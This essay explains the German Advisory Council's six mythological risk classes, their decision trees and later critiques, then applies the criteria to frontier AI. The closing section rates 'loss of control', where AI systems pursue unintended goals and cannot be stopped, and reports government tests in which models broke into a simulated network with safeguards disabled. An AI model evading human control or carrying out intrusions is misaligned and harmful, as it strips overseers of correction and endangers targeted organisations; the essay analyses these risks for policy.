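3. *Could the damage be catastrophic?* If so, the class is Sword of Damocles when the probability is known to be low, and Cyclops when it is unknown.
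4. *Is the damage serious and probable, but a long way off?* Then the class is Cassandra.
5. *Do people react strongly although probability and damage are low?* Then the class is Medusa.

A large dam is a Sword of Damocles risk. Its possible damage exceeds the threshold for a normal risk, and the damage is known because engineers can map the valley that a breach would flood. That damage could be catastrophic, but breaches are rare. For mad cow disease in 1989, the assessor would have stopped at the question about known damage, because nobody could say how many people might die. The disease also lacked the combination of features that defines Pandora's Box, so it was a Pythia risk.

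The 2002 text classes a risk as abnormal if it exceeds any one of the nine criteria's thresholds, but mistakenly classes it as normal if it stays below "any one" of them. A risk that is below some thresholds and above others would therefore be both normal and abnormal. A nuclear power station, for example, would be normal because accidents are improbable and abnormal because they could be severe. Klinke and Renn must have meant that a normal risk stays below all the thresholds, which is also the Council's rule in the 1998 report.

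In 1999, Klinke and Renn expected that experts who agreed on the data could classify a risk "almost automatically". That would require numerical thresholds, which most of the criteria lack.

A risk's class indicates which strategies an authority should try first. The class alone does not settle whether the risk is acceptable, according to the German government's summary in Bundesregierung, so the authority still has to weigh the risk against the benefits.

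### The shorter tree of 1998

The Council intended its decision tree for operators, regulators and anyone else with an interest in a risky activity. Users first decide whether people know enough about the risk to assess it, then whether it lies in the normal area, and finally which class it belongs to. The Council expected most risks to be normal and so not need a class.

The first question in the tree diagram is whether the extent and probability of the risk are known. Taken literally, this would exclude every Cyclops, Pythia and Pandora's Box risk before anyone could classify it. The accompanying text is less strict, requiring a reasoned suspicion that the source causes harm, damage that scientists can at least identify, and a rough estimate of the probability. But no one has even a rough estimate for a Pythia risk, so the tree works only if a reasoned suspicion is enough.

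Without such a suspicion, the risk counts as unknown, and the Council recommends general precautions. Developers should proceed cautiously and contain the activity. Governments should make the systems it might affect more resilient, fund research so that the risk can be properly classified later, and set up an early warning system.

The Council said this branch was meant to avoid "future ozone holes". When chlorofluorocarbons were new, nobody suspected them of damaging the ozone layer, so the 1998 tree would have classed them as an unknown risk. The 2002 tree would have put them in Pandora's Box, because their persistence exceeds a threshold and their damage was unknown, alongside chemicals that there are concrete reasons to suspect. The separate branch seems better for such cases, because a government cannot look for a substitute for every stable gas but can monitor where the gases go.

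The 1998 report has a chapter on dealing with unknown risks. Some options act on the substance or activity, by excluding it, diverting it or limiting its quantity. Others protect whatever it might harm, for instance through modular design, spare capacity and diversity. These protections are useful because they do not depend on knowing what will go wrong. For example, a power grid made of separable modules loses only one module, whether the cause is a storm, a software fault or something nobody has thought of.

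The Council also wanted basic research with no immediate application, so that knowledge would be available before anyone needed it. It introduced an "ignorance quotient", the ratio of all risks to the knowledge available for avoiding or managing them, and asked politicians at least to keep it from getting worse. The quotient can't be measured, since nobody can count the unknown risks, but it is a reasonable reminder that innovation can create risks faster than research explains them.

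The last question in the 1998 tree has six possible answers in no fixed order. WBGU's *Categorization according to risk classes* (2000) leaves the choice to the decision-maker, who compares the risk with six profiles and chooses the best match. The 2002 tree replaces this judgement with a sequence, which makes the result easier to reproduce but means that some criteria are never considered.

### What the order decides

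If nobody knows the extent of damage, the risk can be assigned only to Pythia or Pandora's Box, and the assessor never reaches the question about public reactions. For example, the Council lists the release of transgenic plants under Pythia. These crops also provoked bitter conflict in Europe, but measures to build confidence appear only in the list for Medusa.

Klinke and Renn wrote in 1999 that the other classes also need a procedure that combines analysis with public deliberation when the assessment or the strategy is contentious. An authority can therefore add dialogue to the Pythia list, although the tree has no step for this.

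A potentially catastrophic risk cannot be a Medusa risk, however exaggerated the fear of it. Nuclear power stations, for example, remain in the Damocles class even if the public greatly overestimates the chance of an accident.

Under this order, an authority cannot dismiss people's worries about a new technology as a Medusa case while the damage is unknown or could be catastrophic. This partly answers the objection that calling a risk a Medusa case settles the dispute before anyone has examined it.

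However, the protection depends on answering the question about damage honestly. According to the official working party's 1989 advice, the damage from mad cow disease was unknown, which put the disease in the Pythia class. Ministers who assured the public that beef was safe acted as if the damage were known and small, and that change alone makes the disease look like a Medusa risk.

The order of the questions also reduces the influence of persistency. Once the damage is known, no later question is about how long it lasts. Suppose engineers conclude that a nuclear waste store could leak only slowly, that a leak is very unlikely, and that it would harm few people. The store is then neither Damocles nor Cassandra. If local people protest, it becomes a Medusa risk, although its contents will remain dangerous for thousands of years. An assessor who used the 1998 profiles would at least have to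 compare it with Pandora's Box.

### Profiles with no class or with two

Some risks exceed a threshold and then fit none of the classes, while others match two of them.

| Profile | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, probable and soon | deaths in heatwaves | no class; the Council would ban the cause |
| Known harm that persists, without catastrophe or long delay | a long-lived pollutant with well-studied effects | no class, unless there is strong protest over a small danger |
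| Unjust, but local, limited and without protest | a waste tip beside a poor district | exceeds the equity threshold, then fits no class |
| Great damage, unknown probability, long delay | AIDS | Cyclops, although the delay resembles Cassandra |
| Catastrophic, improbable and widely feared | nuclear power | Damocles, although the protest resembles Medusa |

The lack of a class for serious, probable and immediate harm matters most for natural hazards. Klinke and Renn note that such risks are rare among technologies but frequent in nature. Excluding them makes sense for a factory, because a government can close it, but no government can stop a monsoon. People who live with yearly floods need the measures listed under Damocles and Cyclops, such as building rules, insurance and emergency teams, and they can use them even though their risk has no class.

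Violation of equity has its own threshold, but there is no class for risks that exceed it. A risk such as the waste tip therefore does not count as normal, yet the assessor has no strategy to recommend for it. If the residents protest, the tip may become a Medusa risk, and the first advice is then to build their confidence, although they need a fairer distribution of the harm.

Overlaps between classes are less serious because an authority can combine strategies. The Council had good reason to class AIDS as Cyclops, since behaviour strongly affects how likely the virus is to spread. But an infected person typically feels well for years and can pass the virus on in the meantime. Somebody who looks only at the Cyclops profile could overlook this delay, which makes testing urgent.

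A risk can also change class when its probability is measured over a longer or shorter period. A hundred-year flood is improbable next year, but has a 63 per cent chance of happening within a century and a 95 per cent chance within three. Changing the number of sources counted has the same effect. At the historical rate, a core melt is very unlikely at any one nuclear plant, which fits Damocles, but likely somewhere in the world within fifty years. There may be no class for harm that is both serious and probable.

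A local council deciding on one plant needs to know the chance of an accident there, while a government planning international emergency teams needs to know the chance worldwide. Assessors should therefore state the time period and number of risk sources their estimate covers before they call a risk improbable.

### Classifying harm pathways

Greenhouse gas emissions appear in three classes in the Council's overview table because they can lead to several kinds of damage, and what is known differs from one kind to another.

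| Harm pathway | What people knew in 1998 | Class | First strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions warm the climate gradually and damage vulnerable regions | damage serious and probable, but delayed | Cassandra | strengthen long-term responsibility |
| Fresh water and warmth stop the Atlantic overturning circulation | damage great and fairly clear, probability unknown | Cyclops | find the probability |
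| Warming reinforces itself, or destabilises the West Antarctic ice sheet | neither damage nor probability clear | Pythia | take precautions and limit the effects |

A harm pathway is one route from a source of risk to one kind of damage. The Council assessed 21 "risk potentials", which included technologies, natural events and effects, and never made the pathway its official unit. In practice, though, it often divided a source by its pathways. Nuclear fission appears under Damocles for power stations and under Cyclops for weapons and their early warning systems, and Klinke and Renn discuss transports of nuclear waste as a Medusa problem. The Council also assigned only "certain applications" of genetic engineering to Pythia.

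The pathway is the right unit because most of the criteria have no single value for a technology as a whole. The probability of damage from carbon dioxide, for example, depends on which damage is meant. Some warming has already happened, while the probability that the Atlantic circulation will collapse is disputed, so an average would not describe either. The delay is also far longer for the rise in sea level than for heat.

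Classifying the source by its worst pathway would not work either. All greenhouse gas emissions would then be a Pythia risk, because the damage from self-reinforcing warming is unknown. Putting precaution first would be good advice, but the list for Pythia does not cover short terms of office or the need for commitments that outlast a government, which are the main obstacles to preventing the slow and well-understood part of the damage.

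One good objection to dividing risks by pathway is that authorities license whole plants and products. A regulator cannot approve the part of a chemical works that might pollute a river slowly and refuse the part that might explode. But the regulator can classify each pathway, attach conditions to each, and then decide about the works as a whole. If one pathway is intolerable and no condition can interrupt it, the regulator refuses the whole works.

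A company could also divide a large risk into so many small ones that each looks normal. If each of ten separate pathways has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1 in 100. The Council warned that several normal risks can add up to one in the intermediate area, so an assessor should recombine the pathways. Two pathways need separate classification only if they differ on a criterion that decides the class or if different measures would interrupt them.

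The same measures can also reduce risk along several pathways from one source. Lower emissions reduce all three climate risks, including the one for which research is officially the first priority. An authority that has listed the pathways side by side can see this and act without waiting for the missing probability to be estimated.

### From Pandora's Box to the normal area

A risk's class can change, since the Council wants authorities to move risks into the normal area. The Council illustrates this with a fictitious substance, which it places in the Pandora's Box class because industry uses it worldwide, it is highly persistent, and scientists have good reason to suspect irreversible effects. On the Council's diagram, the substance is in the upper third of the intermediate area, and its range of uncertainty extends into the intolerable area.

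In the version that ends well, the substance passes through three more classes:

| Move | Measure that causes it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pandora's Box to Pythia | limits that stop the substance from spreading worldwide | the possible reach of the harm |
| Pythia to Cyclops | research that determines the damage, which proves to be large | knowledge |
| Cyclops to Damocles | research that determines the probability, which proves to be low | knowledge |
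| Damocles to the normal area | technical and other measures that reduce the largest possible damage | the damage itself |

The substance could take a different path at each stage. If early research confirms the suspected lasting and irreversible harm, the substance moves into the intolerable area, and governments should replace or ban it. If the damage would appear only after a long delay, a ban has little political chance. The substance then becomes a Cassandra risk, and governments first have to build support for replacing it.

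Cyclops is the central class in the Council's diagram. A Cyclops risk moves to Damocles if its probability is found to be low. If the probability is high, the risk moves to Cassandra when the damage is delayed, and its source is banned when the damage is not. If engineers can reduce the damage to an ordinary level, the risk moves straight to the normal area. If efforts to reduce the damage of a Damocles risk fail, society must make a basic decision about whether the benefits justify living with a possible catastrophe.

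People may not believe that a substance's risk has fallen even when it has, and the substance then moves into the Medusa class for some time. At this stage the Council also wants a critical check that the measures have really reduced the risk, because the doubters may be right.

Mad cow disease was reclassified in fewer steps than the substance. In the Council's diagram, a Pythia risk moves directly to the normal area once its possible damage is known to be small, or to Medusa if the public is still alarmed.

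Two of the four moves in the table do not make anyone safer. As a risk moves from Pythia to Damocles, the substance remains as dangerous as before, and scientists only learn more about it. That knowledge lets an authority replace broad precautions with measures aimed at the actual danger, which Klinke and Renn describe as a shift from precautionary to science-based strategies. But an official report that counted each change of class as progress would be misleading.

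The first move, from Pandora's Box to Pythia, is also harder than it looks, because the substance is already used worldwide and limits on new releases do not bring back what has escaped. It would be more accurate to distinguish two harm pathways. Future production can move to Pythia, while the stock already in the environment remains in Pandora's Box. The move is possible only if Pandora's Box requires worldwide spread as well as persistence. The Council's overview table lists only persistence, and by that criterion the substance would have to stay in Pandora's Box.

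The Council describes how research moves risks towards greater certainty, but experience can also reduce certainty. After Fukushima, it was harder to claim that the probability of a core melt was well known, and nuclear power moved some way from Damocles towards Cyclops. A complete diagram would also need arrows towards lower certainty, and authorities would need to reassess risks they had already classified.

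The Council admits that moving a risk through all these stages takes time, institutions, money and continuous scientific monitoring. It considers this effort worthwhile for global threats and calls its framework logically consistent and politically practicable. "Logically consistent" is too generous, because some risk profiles have no class. On practicability, *A new and better way of classifying and managing risks* (2010), an online review, raised the question of what had become of the scheme after ten years. It mentioned one keen user, the Norwegian safety researcher Jan Hovden, who referred to the scheme extensively in his work on risk and vulnerability.

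### The Bayesian criticism

A more fundamental criticism concerns the idea of an unknown probability, which separates Cyclops from Damocles. In *A new perspective on Renn and Klinke's approach to risk evaluation*, Kristensen, Aven and Ford (2006) argue that understanding risk differently could simplify and improve the scheme's description of it. They want analysts to focus on the possible consequences, expressed as observable quantities, and on the uncertainty about their future values. They propose their own risk characteristics and recommend strategies to match.

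The disagreement is about what a probability is. If it is a relative frequency, such as the share of black balls in an urn, it is a fact about the world that people can know well or badly. The Council's certainty of assessment depends on this view. For a Bayesian, a probability expresses how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows, so there is no true figure for the person to be uncertain about. In this view, an assessor who says that the probability of a flood is unknown has not completed the assessment.

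Observable quantities have a practical advantage because predictions about them can be checked. An analyst can predict how many reactor cores will melt worldwide in the next ten years, and anyone can count them afterwards, whereas nobody can observe a core-melt frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The Council's remark that two early accidents would not refute the frequency then matters much less, because those accidents would be direct evidence against the prediction.

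Defenders of the six classes can reply that two equal probabilities may deserve very different treatment. In the Council's urn example, if somebody has counted the balls and 5 per cent are black, the probability of drawing a black one stays at 5 per cent whatever the next draw brings. If people have only seen one black ball in 20 draws, a Bayesian who initially considered every mixture equally likely would put the probability that the next ball is black at 2/22, or about 9 per cent. If that ball is black, the probability for the following draw rises to 3/23, or about 13 per cent.

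A Bayesian can therefore distinguish Damocles from Cyclops without calling any probability "unknown". New evidence would hardly change the probability of a Damocles risk but could greatly change that of a Cyclops risk, which is also why research comes first for Cyclops risks. The classes stay the same, but the question in the decision tree has to change from whether the probability is known to how much new evidence could change it.

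A single figure can also hide how weak the evidence behind it is. A government told "9 per cent" may plan as if that probability were firmly established. Aven (2010), in *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk*, reports the view of Stirling, one of Renn's co-authors on precaution, that using risk assessment without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is irrational and unscientific. That view is an argument for keeping Pythia and Pandora's Box separate from the other classes.

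The two positions are closer than they appear. Aven, in *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, makes uncertainty part of the definition of risk and treats probabilities as tools for describing it. He develops one version of the framework with relative frequencies and another with Bayesian probabilities. Aven, Renn and others later wrote a joint paper on the foundations of risk analysis (Aven, Andersen et al., 2015). Both positions imply that anyone classifying a risk should record the evidence beside the probability, because a low probability supports the Damocles class only if that evidence is strong.

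## Where disagreement among experts fits

Two experts can study the same evidence and put a risk in different classes. None of the six profiles includes disagreement, although certainty of assessment is closely related. In their 2002 article in *Risk Analysis*, Klinke and Renn extended the scheme in a way that might seem to account for disagreement. They named three challenges that make risks hard to manage (complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity) and assigned two of the six classes to each.

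### Three challenges

*Complexity* means that an effect is hard to trace back to its causes, for example because several pollutants together do more harm than each would alone, or because the harm appears decades later.

*Uncertainty* is the doubt experts still have after modelling cause and effect as well as they can. It often follows from complexity, but a simple process can be uncertain too if nobody has studied it or chance plays a large part.

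*Ambiguity* means that people draw different, legitimate conclusions from the same accepted evidence. Some economists use the word differently, to mean unknown probabilities. Renn (2008) distinguishes two forms in *White Paper on Risk Governance*, which the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) first published in 2005. The ambiguity would be *interpretative* if every laboratory found that radiation from a phone makes certain brain cells more active, but people disagreed about whether that is damage or a harmless response of the body. Bicycle helmets involve *normative* ambiguity because countries disagree about whether the state should make adults wear them, even though the statistics and their meaning are clear.

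Each challenge has its own management style. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, also say who should take part in the discussion:

| Challenge | Risk classes | Management style | Who discusses what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Sword of Damocles, Cyclops | risk-based | experts discuss the facts |
| Uncertainty | Pythia, Pandora's Box | precaution-based | experts and affected groups discuss how much protection is too much or too little |
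| Ambiguity | Cassandra, Medusa | discourse-based | citizens discuss values and look for a solution they can live with |

### Do the pairs fit?

The middle row fits well, because the Pythia and Pandora's Box profiles consist almost entirely of uncertainty.

The first row, which puts Damocles and Cyclops risks under complexity, is less convincing. Damocles risks include meteorites, which are not complex, as well as large chemical works, which are. Cyclops risks are distinguished by their unknown probability, which is uncertainty by any definition. Klinke and Renn partly concede this when they say that Cyclops risks need a mixture of risk-based and precautionary strategies. In the white paper, Renn even gives earthquakes as an example of high uncertainty, although the Council classes them as Cyclops risks, which the table puts under complexity.

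The third row has a deeper problem. Cassandra and Medusa both assume that experts largely agree and that the public is wrong about the danger. A risk can be ambiguous even when experts agree, as with the helmets, but only legitimate interpretations of the evidence count towards ambiguity, and a mistake about the size of a danger is not one.

If some villagers oppose a phone mast because they are sure it will give them cancer, and they are wrong, the mast is a Medusa risk without ambiguity. If their neighbours oppose it because the company never asked them, the conflict is about values, and the neighbours have not overestimated the risk. Pesticide residues in food, Klinke and Renn's example of ambiguity, can be read in the same two ways. Most analysts consider the risk extremely low, but many people still want strict rules. Some of them may overestimate the danger, while others may object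 to consuming any amount of a chemical for someone else's profit. An authority that cannot tell the two groups apart will explain toxicology even to people who want a say in the decision.

Cassandra fits somewhat better, since people who accept every forecast can honestly disagree about how much to give up for people living a hundred years from now. But the myth is about disbelief, and a debate about what sacrifices are fair will not persuade anyone who thinks the forecasts are wrong.

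The best examples of ambiguity are in other classes. The main example in the 2002 article is genetically modified crops, which the Council lists under Pythia. Nuclear power is a Damocles risk, a class the table assigns to experts and calculation, but Renn names it as a case of normative ambiguity, which calls for involving citizens and debating values.

Modified crops appear under two challenges in other texts as well. When Renn presented his and his colleagues' precaution research in the European Parliament in October 2003, he put "green biotechnology" under uncertainty and "genetic engineering" under controversy. The white paper classifies the long-term effects of releasing modified species as uncertainty and modified food as normative ambiguity.

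One risk can raise all three challenges at once, because each challenge belongs to a particular question about the risk. For example, it is uncertain whether a genetically modified crop will pass its new genes to wild plants and what would happen if it did, while whether a country with plenty of food needs the crop is a question of values. Renn and Stirling describe the challenges as features of a threat, with seriousness as a fourth, and a threat can have several features. It is therefore a mistake to pair each class with only one challenge.

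### The Council's dispute over modified crops

The Council's own experts disagreed about modified crops. In the 2002 article, Klinke and Renn describe how two camps argued about the risk, and how it helped to take incertitude apart. They divide it into four components:

- *Variability.* The same exposure affects individuals differently. A new protein in maize might cause an allergy in a few people and do nothing to the rest.
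- *Measurement error.* This includes both random and systematic errors, such as those from small samples or from applying results in rats to people.
- *Indeterminacy.* Chance is part of the process itself. Whether pollen from a field reaches a wild relative of the crop depends on the wind and on where the bees happen to go.
- *Lack of knowledge.* Nobody has studied the effect or thought of it, or the model leaves out something that matters.

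A hypothetical case shows why the division is useful. One ecologist says the risk of a new crop is well understood, because careful field trials gave the same result every time. Another says it is hardly understood at all, because the trials lasted three years on a few hectares and farmers may grow the crop for thirty years on millions. Both may be right, since the first is talking about measurement error and the second about lack of knowledge. If they rate the four components separately, they may find that they agree on every rating and differ only about which one should decide the matter.

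Separating the components let each camp in the Council see how the other had reached its verdict, but neither camp changed its own. This suggests that the dispute was never only about facts. Field trials cannot show how heavily unexamined dangers should count against a useful product, and experts have no special authority to decide it. By Renn's later definitions, part of the disagreement was a normative ambiguity among scientists, which the Pythia label does not show.

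The white paper has a slightly different list of five components. Renn also claims that research can reduce variability and modelling error, but not chance, the limits of models or ignorance. He seems to have variability and ignorance the wrong way round. Research can identify who is allergic to a protein, but it cannot make everybody react alike. It can sometimes remove ignorance, as it did when chemists discovered what chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer. An authority that believed Renn's classification would stop looking for unknown effects.

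### What happened to the crops

Other German advisers shared the Council's classification. *Umweltgutachten 2004*, a report by the government's Advisory Council on the Environment (SRU), found large gaps in knowledge about the probability and extent of ecological damage from modified crops, and cited the WBGU on this point.

Farmers now grow genetically modified crops on about 200 million hectares, and much of the factual uncertainty has gone. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the modified foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. They also found that weeds had become resistant to the herbicide that many of the crops tolerate, and called this a major agricultural problem. The risk from eating the crops already in use has moved from Pythia towards the normal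 area. The resistant weeds are a fairly well-known harm, though a much smaller one than many people had feared. Neither finding establishes how risky a crop with a new property would be.

The conflict in Europe outlasted the uncertainty, and surveys that Renn cites had already shown why it might. People doubted that rich countries needed genetically modified food, feared losing control over what they ate, disliked industrial farming and thought it wrong to tamper with nature. Studies of toxicity address none of these concerns. Since 2015, European Union law has let member states ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy, and more than half used this option within the first year. Regulators assess a crop's safety for the whole Union, and each country decides whether it wants the crop. The law thus separates the two kinds of disagreement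 that the risk class had combined.

### A place for a disputed risk

In the white paper, Renn attributes scientific dissent to complexity, meaning that the causes are hard to trace. He says experts should first try to settle the matter among themselves. They can combine all the existing studies in one analysis, or use the Delphi method, in which each expert gives an estimate, sees the others' estimates and may then revise their own. If wide margins remain, the authority should switch to the precautionary strategies.

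The six classes cannot reproduce that sensible sequence. Complexity belongs to the Damocles and Cyclops classes, and a Damocles risk requires high certainty about both probability and damage, which a risk that experts dispute does not have.

A risk that experts disagree about fits into the scheme only if the disagreement is counted as low certainty of assessment, because an authority that cannot tell which experts are right is itself uncertain. The risk is a Cyclops risk if the experts disagree only about the probability of a great harm, and a Pythia or Pandora's Box risk if they disagree about the damage.

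A calculation supports this translation. Suppose that in one case all experts agree, based on long records, that a serious accident has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. In another case, half the experts are confident that the chance is 0.1 per cent and half are confident that it is 9.9 per cent. The average is 5 per cent in both cases. Suppose also that 20 years then pass without an accident.

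| | Everyone agrees on 5% | Half say 0.1%, half say 9.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate at the start | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of 20 years without an accident | 36% | 98% if the first half is right, 12% if the second is |
| Estimate after 20 years without an accident | 5% | about 1.2% |

In the second case, an authority that trusted both halves equally at first should now be about 89 per cent sure that the optimists are right. New evidence changes its estimate a great deal, as it does for a Cyclops risk, but would hardly change it for a Damocles risk. Waiting for that evidence is dangerous, however, because if the pessimists are right, there is an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident in the meantime. Research that can distinguish the two views without an accident is much better, and until it exists there is a good case for precaution.

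Low certainty can mean that nobody understands a risk or that two confident camps disagree about it, and the authority needs to know which. A good study will inform everybody in the first case, but in the second, each camp may find reasons to dismiss a study that goes against it. Before paying for the research, the authority should therefore ask both camps which result would change their minds.

The authority should also avoid averaging the two views. Renn suggests that experts who contradict each other draw a curve showing, for each amount of damage, the probability of greater losses. This requires them to state their assumptions. But a single curve with a margin of error suits a group whose members are all unsure. For two confident camps, it would centre on a figure like the 5 per cent above, which neither believes, so two curves would be more honest.

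Treating disagreement as lower certainty has another weakness, because almost every subject has some dissenters and a few of them are paid to dissent. If any disagreement lowers certainty, a single expert can keep a risk out of the Damocles or Medusa class. Who benefits from doubt depends on the rule for acting. If an authority needs proof before it intervenes, manufactured doubt protects a harmful product, which is why the tobacco industry spread it. Under the Pythia strategies, doubt leads to precaution, so arguing that nobody knows helps a manufacturer little but helps the opponents of a harmless product a lot.

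Disputes of this kind are often about whether a risk belongs in the Medusa or the Pythia class. Most experts may think the public's fear is unfounded, while a minority thinks the damage could be serious. The class then depends on whether the minority has a serious argument, which can't be judged by the number of experts on each side.

Under the six classes, a risk on which experts disagree about the facts therefore counts as just another uncertain risk. The classes do not account for disagreement about values, which can arise over a risk in any class and which more research will not resolve.

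### Who decides on the class

In 2002, Klinke and Renn proposed a procedure for disputed risks. Experts first deliberate and draw up the risk's profile. A panel of experts, regulators and stakeholders (the organised groups affected by the risk or by the measures against it) then decides on the class.

It is important that the experts complete their profile of the risk before the panel discusses it. Otherwise, a company on the panel that wants its product classed as a Medusa risk and a protest group that prefers Pythia might bargain over how long a chemical lasts in the soil. Once the panel has the profile, it can concentrate on the questions that measurement leaves open. The experts should record their dissenting views in the profile, since otherwise the panel would not know that there was anything to decide.

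The white paper describes a similar panel, a "screening board" of assessors, risk managers and stakeholders. It meets earlier, before the detailed assessment, because it decides what kind of assessment the risk will get. The board therefore has to judge how uncertain a risk is before anyone has studied it in detail. Renn allows for this by letting the classification change as data come in, and warns that risks that seem simple often turn out not to be.

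If the members cannot agree, the white paper suggests a detailed worst-case analysis of whether people could detect the harm in time and remove its source. This is the most useful idea in the procedure, because the two sides can answer that question without agreeing on how likely the harm is. For example, they might accept a sterile crop on a few monitored fields but refuse one that breeds with wild plants.

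Marjolein van Asselt, a Dutch researcher on uncertainty, criticised the white paper for linking each type of risk too rigidly to one form of discussion. Renn accepts that the scheme is extremely simplified and offers it as a guide to be adapted to each case. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that a risk's label is not enough to decide who should take part in the discussion.

### What became of the scheme

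The German government praised the classification in April 2000 but was much less enthusiastic about the proposed United Nations Risk Assessment Panel, which was supposed to apply it worldwide. The Council wanted the panel to provide early warnings, evaluate monitoring data, spread knowledge, introduce an international procedure for evaluating risks, and identify the most important subjects. According to Bundesregierung, the government agreed that an international body should harmonise the methods, but thought an existing one, such as the UN Environment Programme or the World Health Organization, could do so. It first wanted to see how a new UN task force on natural disasters performed. It also preferred national relief teams with international coordination to the permanent international unit the Council had in mind.

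The United Nations never set up the panel. Governments have instead created separate bodies for different subjects. The climate panel already existed in 1998, a panel on biodiversity followed in 2012, and panels on chemicals and on artificial intelligence followed in 2025. Each can judge the risks in its own field, but none has the task of comparing risks across fields, such as those from a pesticide and an ice sheet, which was the purpose of the six classes.

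The scheme had more influence through Renn's later work. He chaired the team that wrote the 2005 white paper for the IRGC, an independent organisation based in Switzerland. The white paper keeps much of the Council's report, including the three areas (now "acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable") and the use of persistency and ubiquity as stand-ins for unknown harm. But it sorts risks by the three challenges instead of the six classes, and adds a fourth group for simple risks.

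A "simple" risk can still be large. Car accidents kill more than a million people a year, but they are in this group because their causes are obvious and the statistics are good. Klinke and Renn had excluded them from the six classes because each accident does only limited damage, so the new scheme covers a wider range of risks.

The white paper's classification also handles disagreement better than the six mythological classes do, since it places disputes about facts under complexity or uncertainty and disputes about values under ambiguity. But it loses the main insight of the Cassandra class. The white paper uses climate change as an example of both interpretative and normative ambiguity, and it has no group for dangers that experts understand well but governments put off addressing because the damage will come late.

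Klinke and Renn initially kept the myths, and the 2006 article presents all six classes alongside the three challenges. In *Inclusive Resilience*, Renn (2016) kept the three management styles and linked them to a society's capacity to adapt, cope and let people participate. IRGC (2017) published a revised introduction to its framework and still offers the original white paper on its website.

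## What is known about frontier AI on each criterion

The Council devised its criteria for reactors, pesticides and ice sheets, but they also apply to newer technologies such as frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Such models write text and software, and as "agents" they work through long computer tasks by themselves.

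Like greenhouse gases, they can lead to several kinds of damage. Four harm pathways need separate ratings:

- *Cyberattacks.* Somebody uses a model to break into computers, for instance those of a hospital or a power company.
- *Biological weapons.* Somebody uses a model's help to make and release a dangerous pathogen.
- *Loss of control.* AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people can no longer stop them.
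- *Gradual loss of influence.* Companies and governments hand more and more work and decisions to AI, until people have little say over the economy and institutions.

The table rates each pathway on the eight criteria from 1998 and on equity. The ratings are judgements, and there is much less evidence for the last two columns than for the first.

| Criterion | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Gradual loss of influence |
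|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of occurrence | ordinary attacks certain; catastrophe uncertain | uncertain, probably low in any one year | uncertain; estimates run from almost 0 to 10% a year or more | uncertain |
| Certainty about probability | high for ordinary attacks, low for a catastrophe | low | very low | very low |
| Extent of damage | rather high | high (millions of deaths) | high (up to human extinction) | uncertain, potentially high |
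| Certainty about damage | rather high | rather high for known pathogens, low for new ones | rather low | low |
| Ubiquity | cross-border to global | global | global | global |
| Persistency | mostly low | rather low, unless the pathogen stays | high | high |
| Irreversibility | mostly low | rather high | high | uncertain, grows with dependence |
| Delay effect | low (hours to weeks) | low (weeks to months) | unknown | high (years to decades) |
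| Mobilisation potential | rather low so far | rather low so far | rather high and rising | rather high, mainly over jobs |
| Violation of equity | high | high | high | high |

### Cyberattacks

Researchers can let a model attack a simulated company network, called a cyber range, without harming anybody, so this pathway has the best evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its most striking result on 1 December 2026. The range, Zero Energy, has strong security controls, and according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody had planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building the range, and gives these results:

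| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, so a longer series might include some failures. The cost matters more, because at $168 an attempt, an attacker could try a thousand companies for $168,000.

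The conditions favoured the models, though. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An alert team might well notice an intruder within 15 hours. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test that included real software and hardware. The model solved 39 per cent of the "hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "elite" ones.

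OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers its own results consistent with the rating. Results from one simulated network cannot establish what a model could do to many real ones, but they make the rating hard to dismiss.

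Criminals mostly use weaker models. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing far more security flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The increase had therefore begun roughly two to three months before the NCSC announced it, a long time when models improve this fast.

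Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes NCSC officials as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. The attackers combined cheap open models with software that companies use to test their own defences. In one case, an agent given only rudimentary instructions broke into an Argentine healthcare organisation within 90 minutes. So far AI has made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, with little sign that criminals can do more damage per attack than before.

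The frequency of ordinary attacks is fairly well known. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Ordinary attacks are certain to continue, but the chance of a much larger one is uncertain. The malicious program NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that a major attack on payment systems could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. No such attack has ever happened, and its probability is hard to estimate from records of smaller ones.

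### Biological weapons

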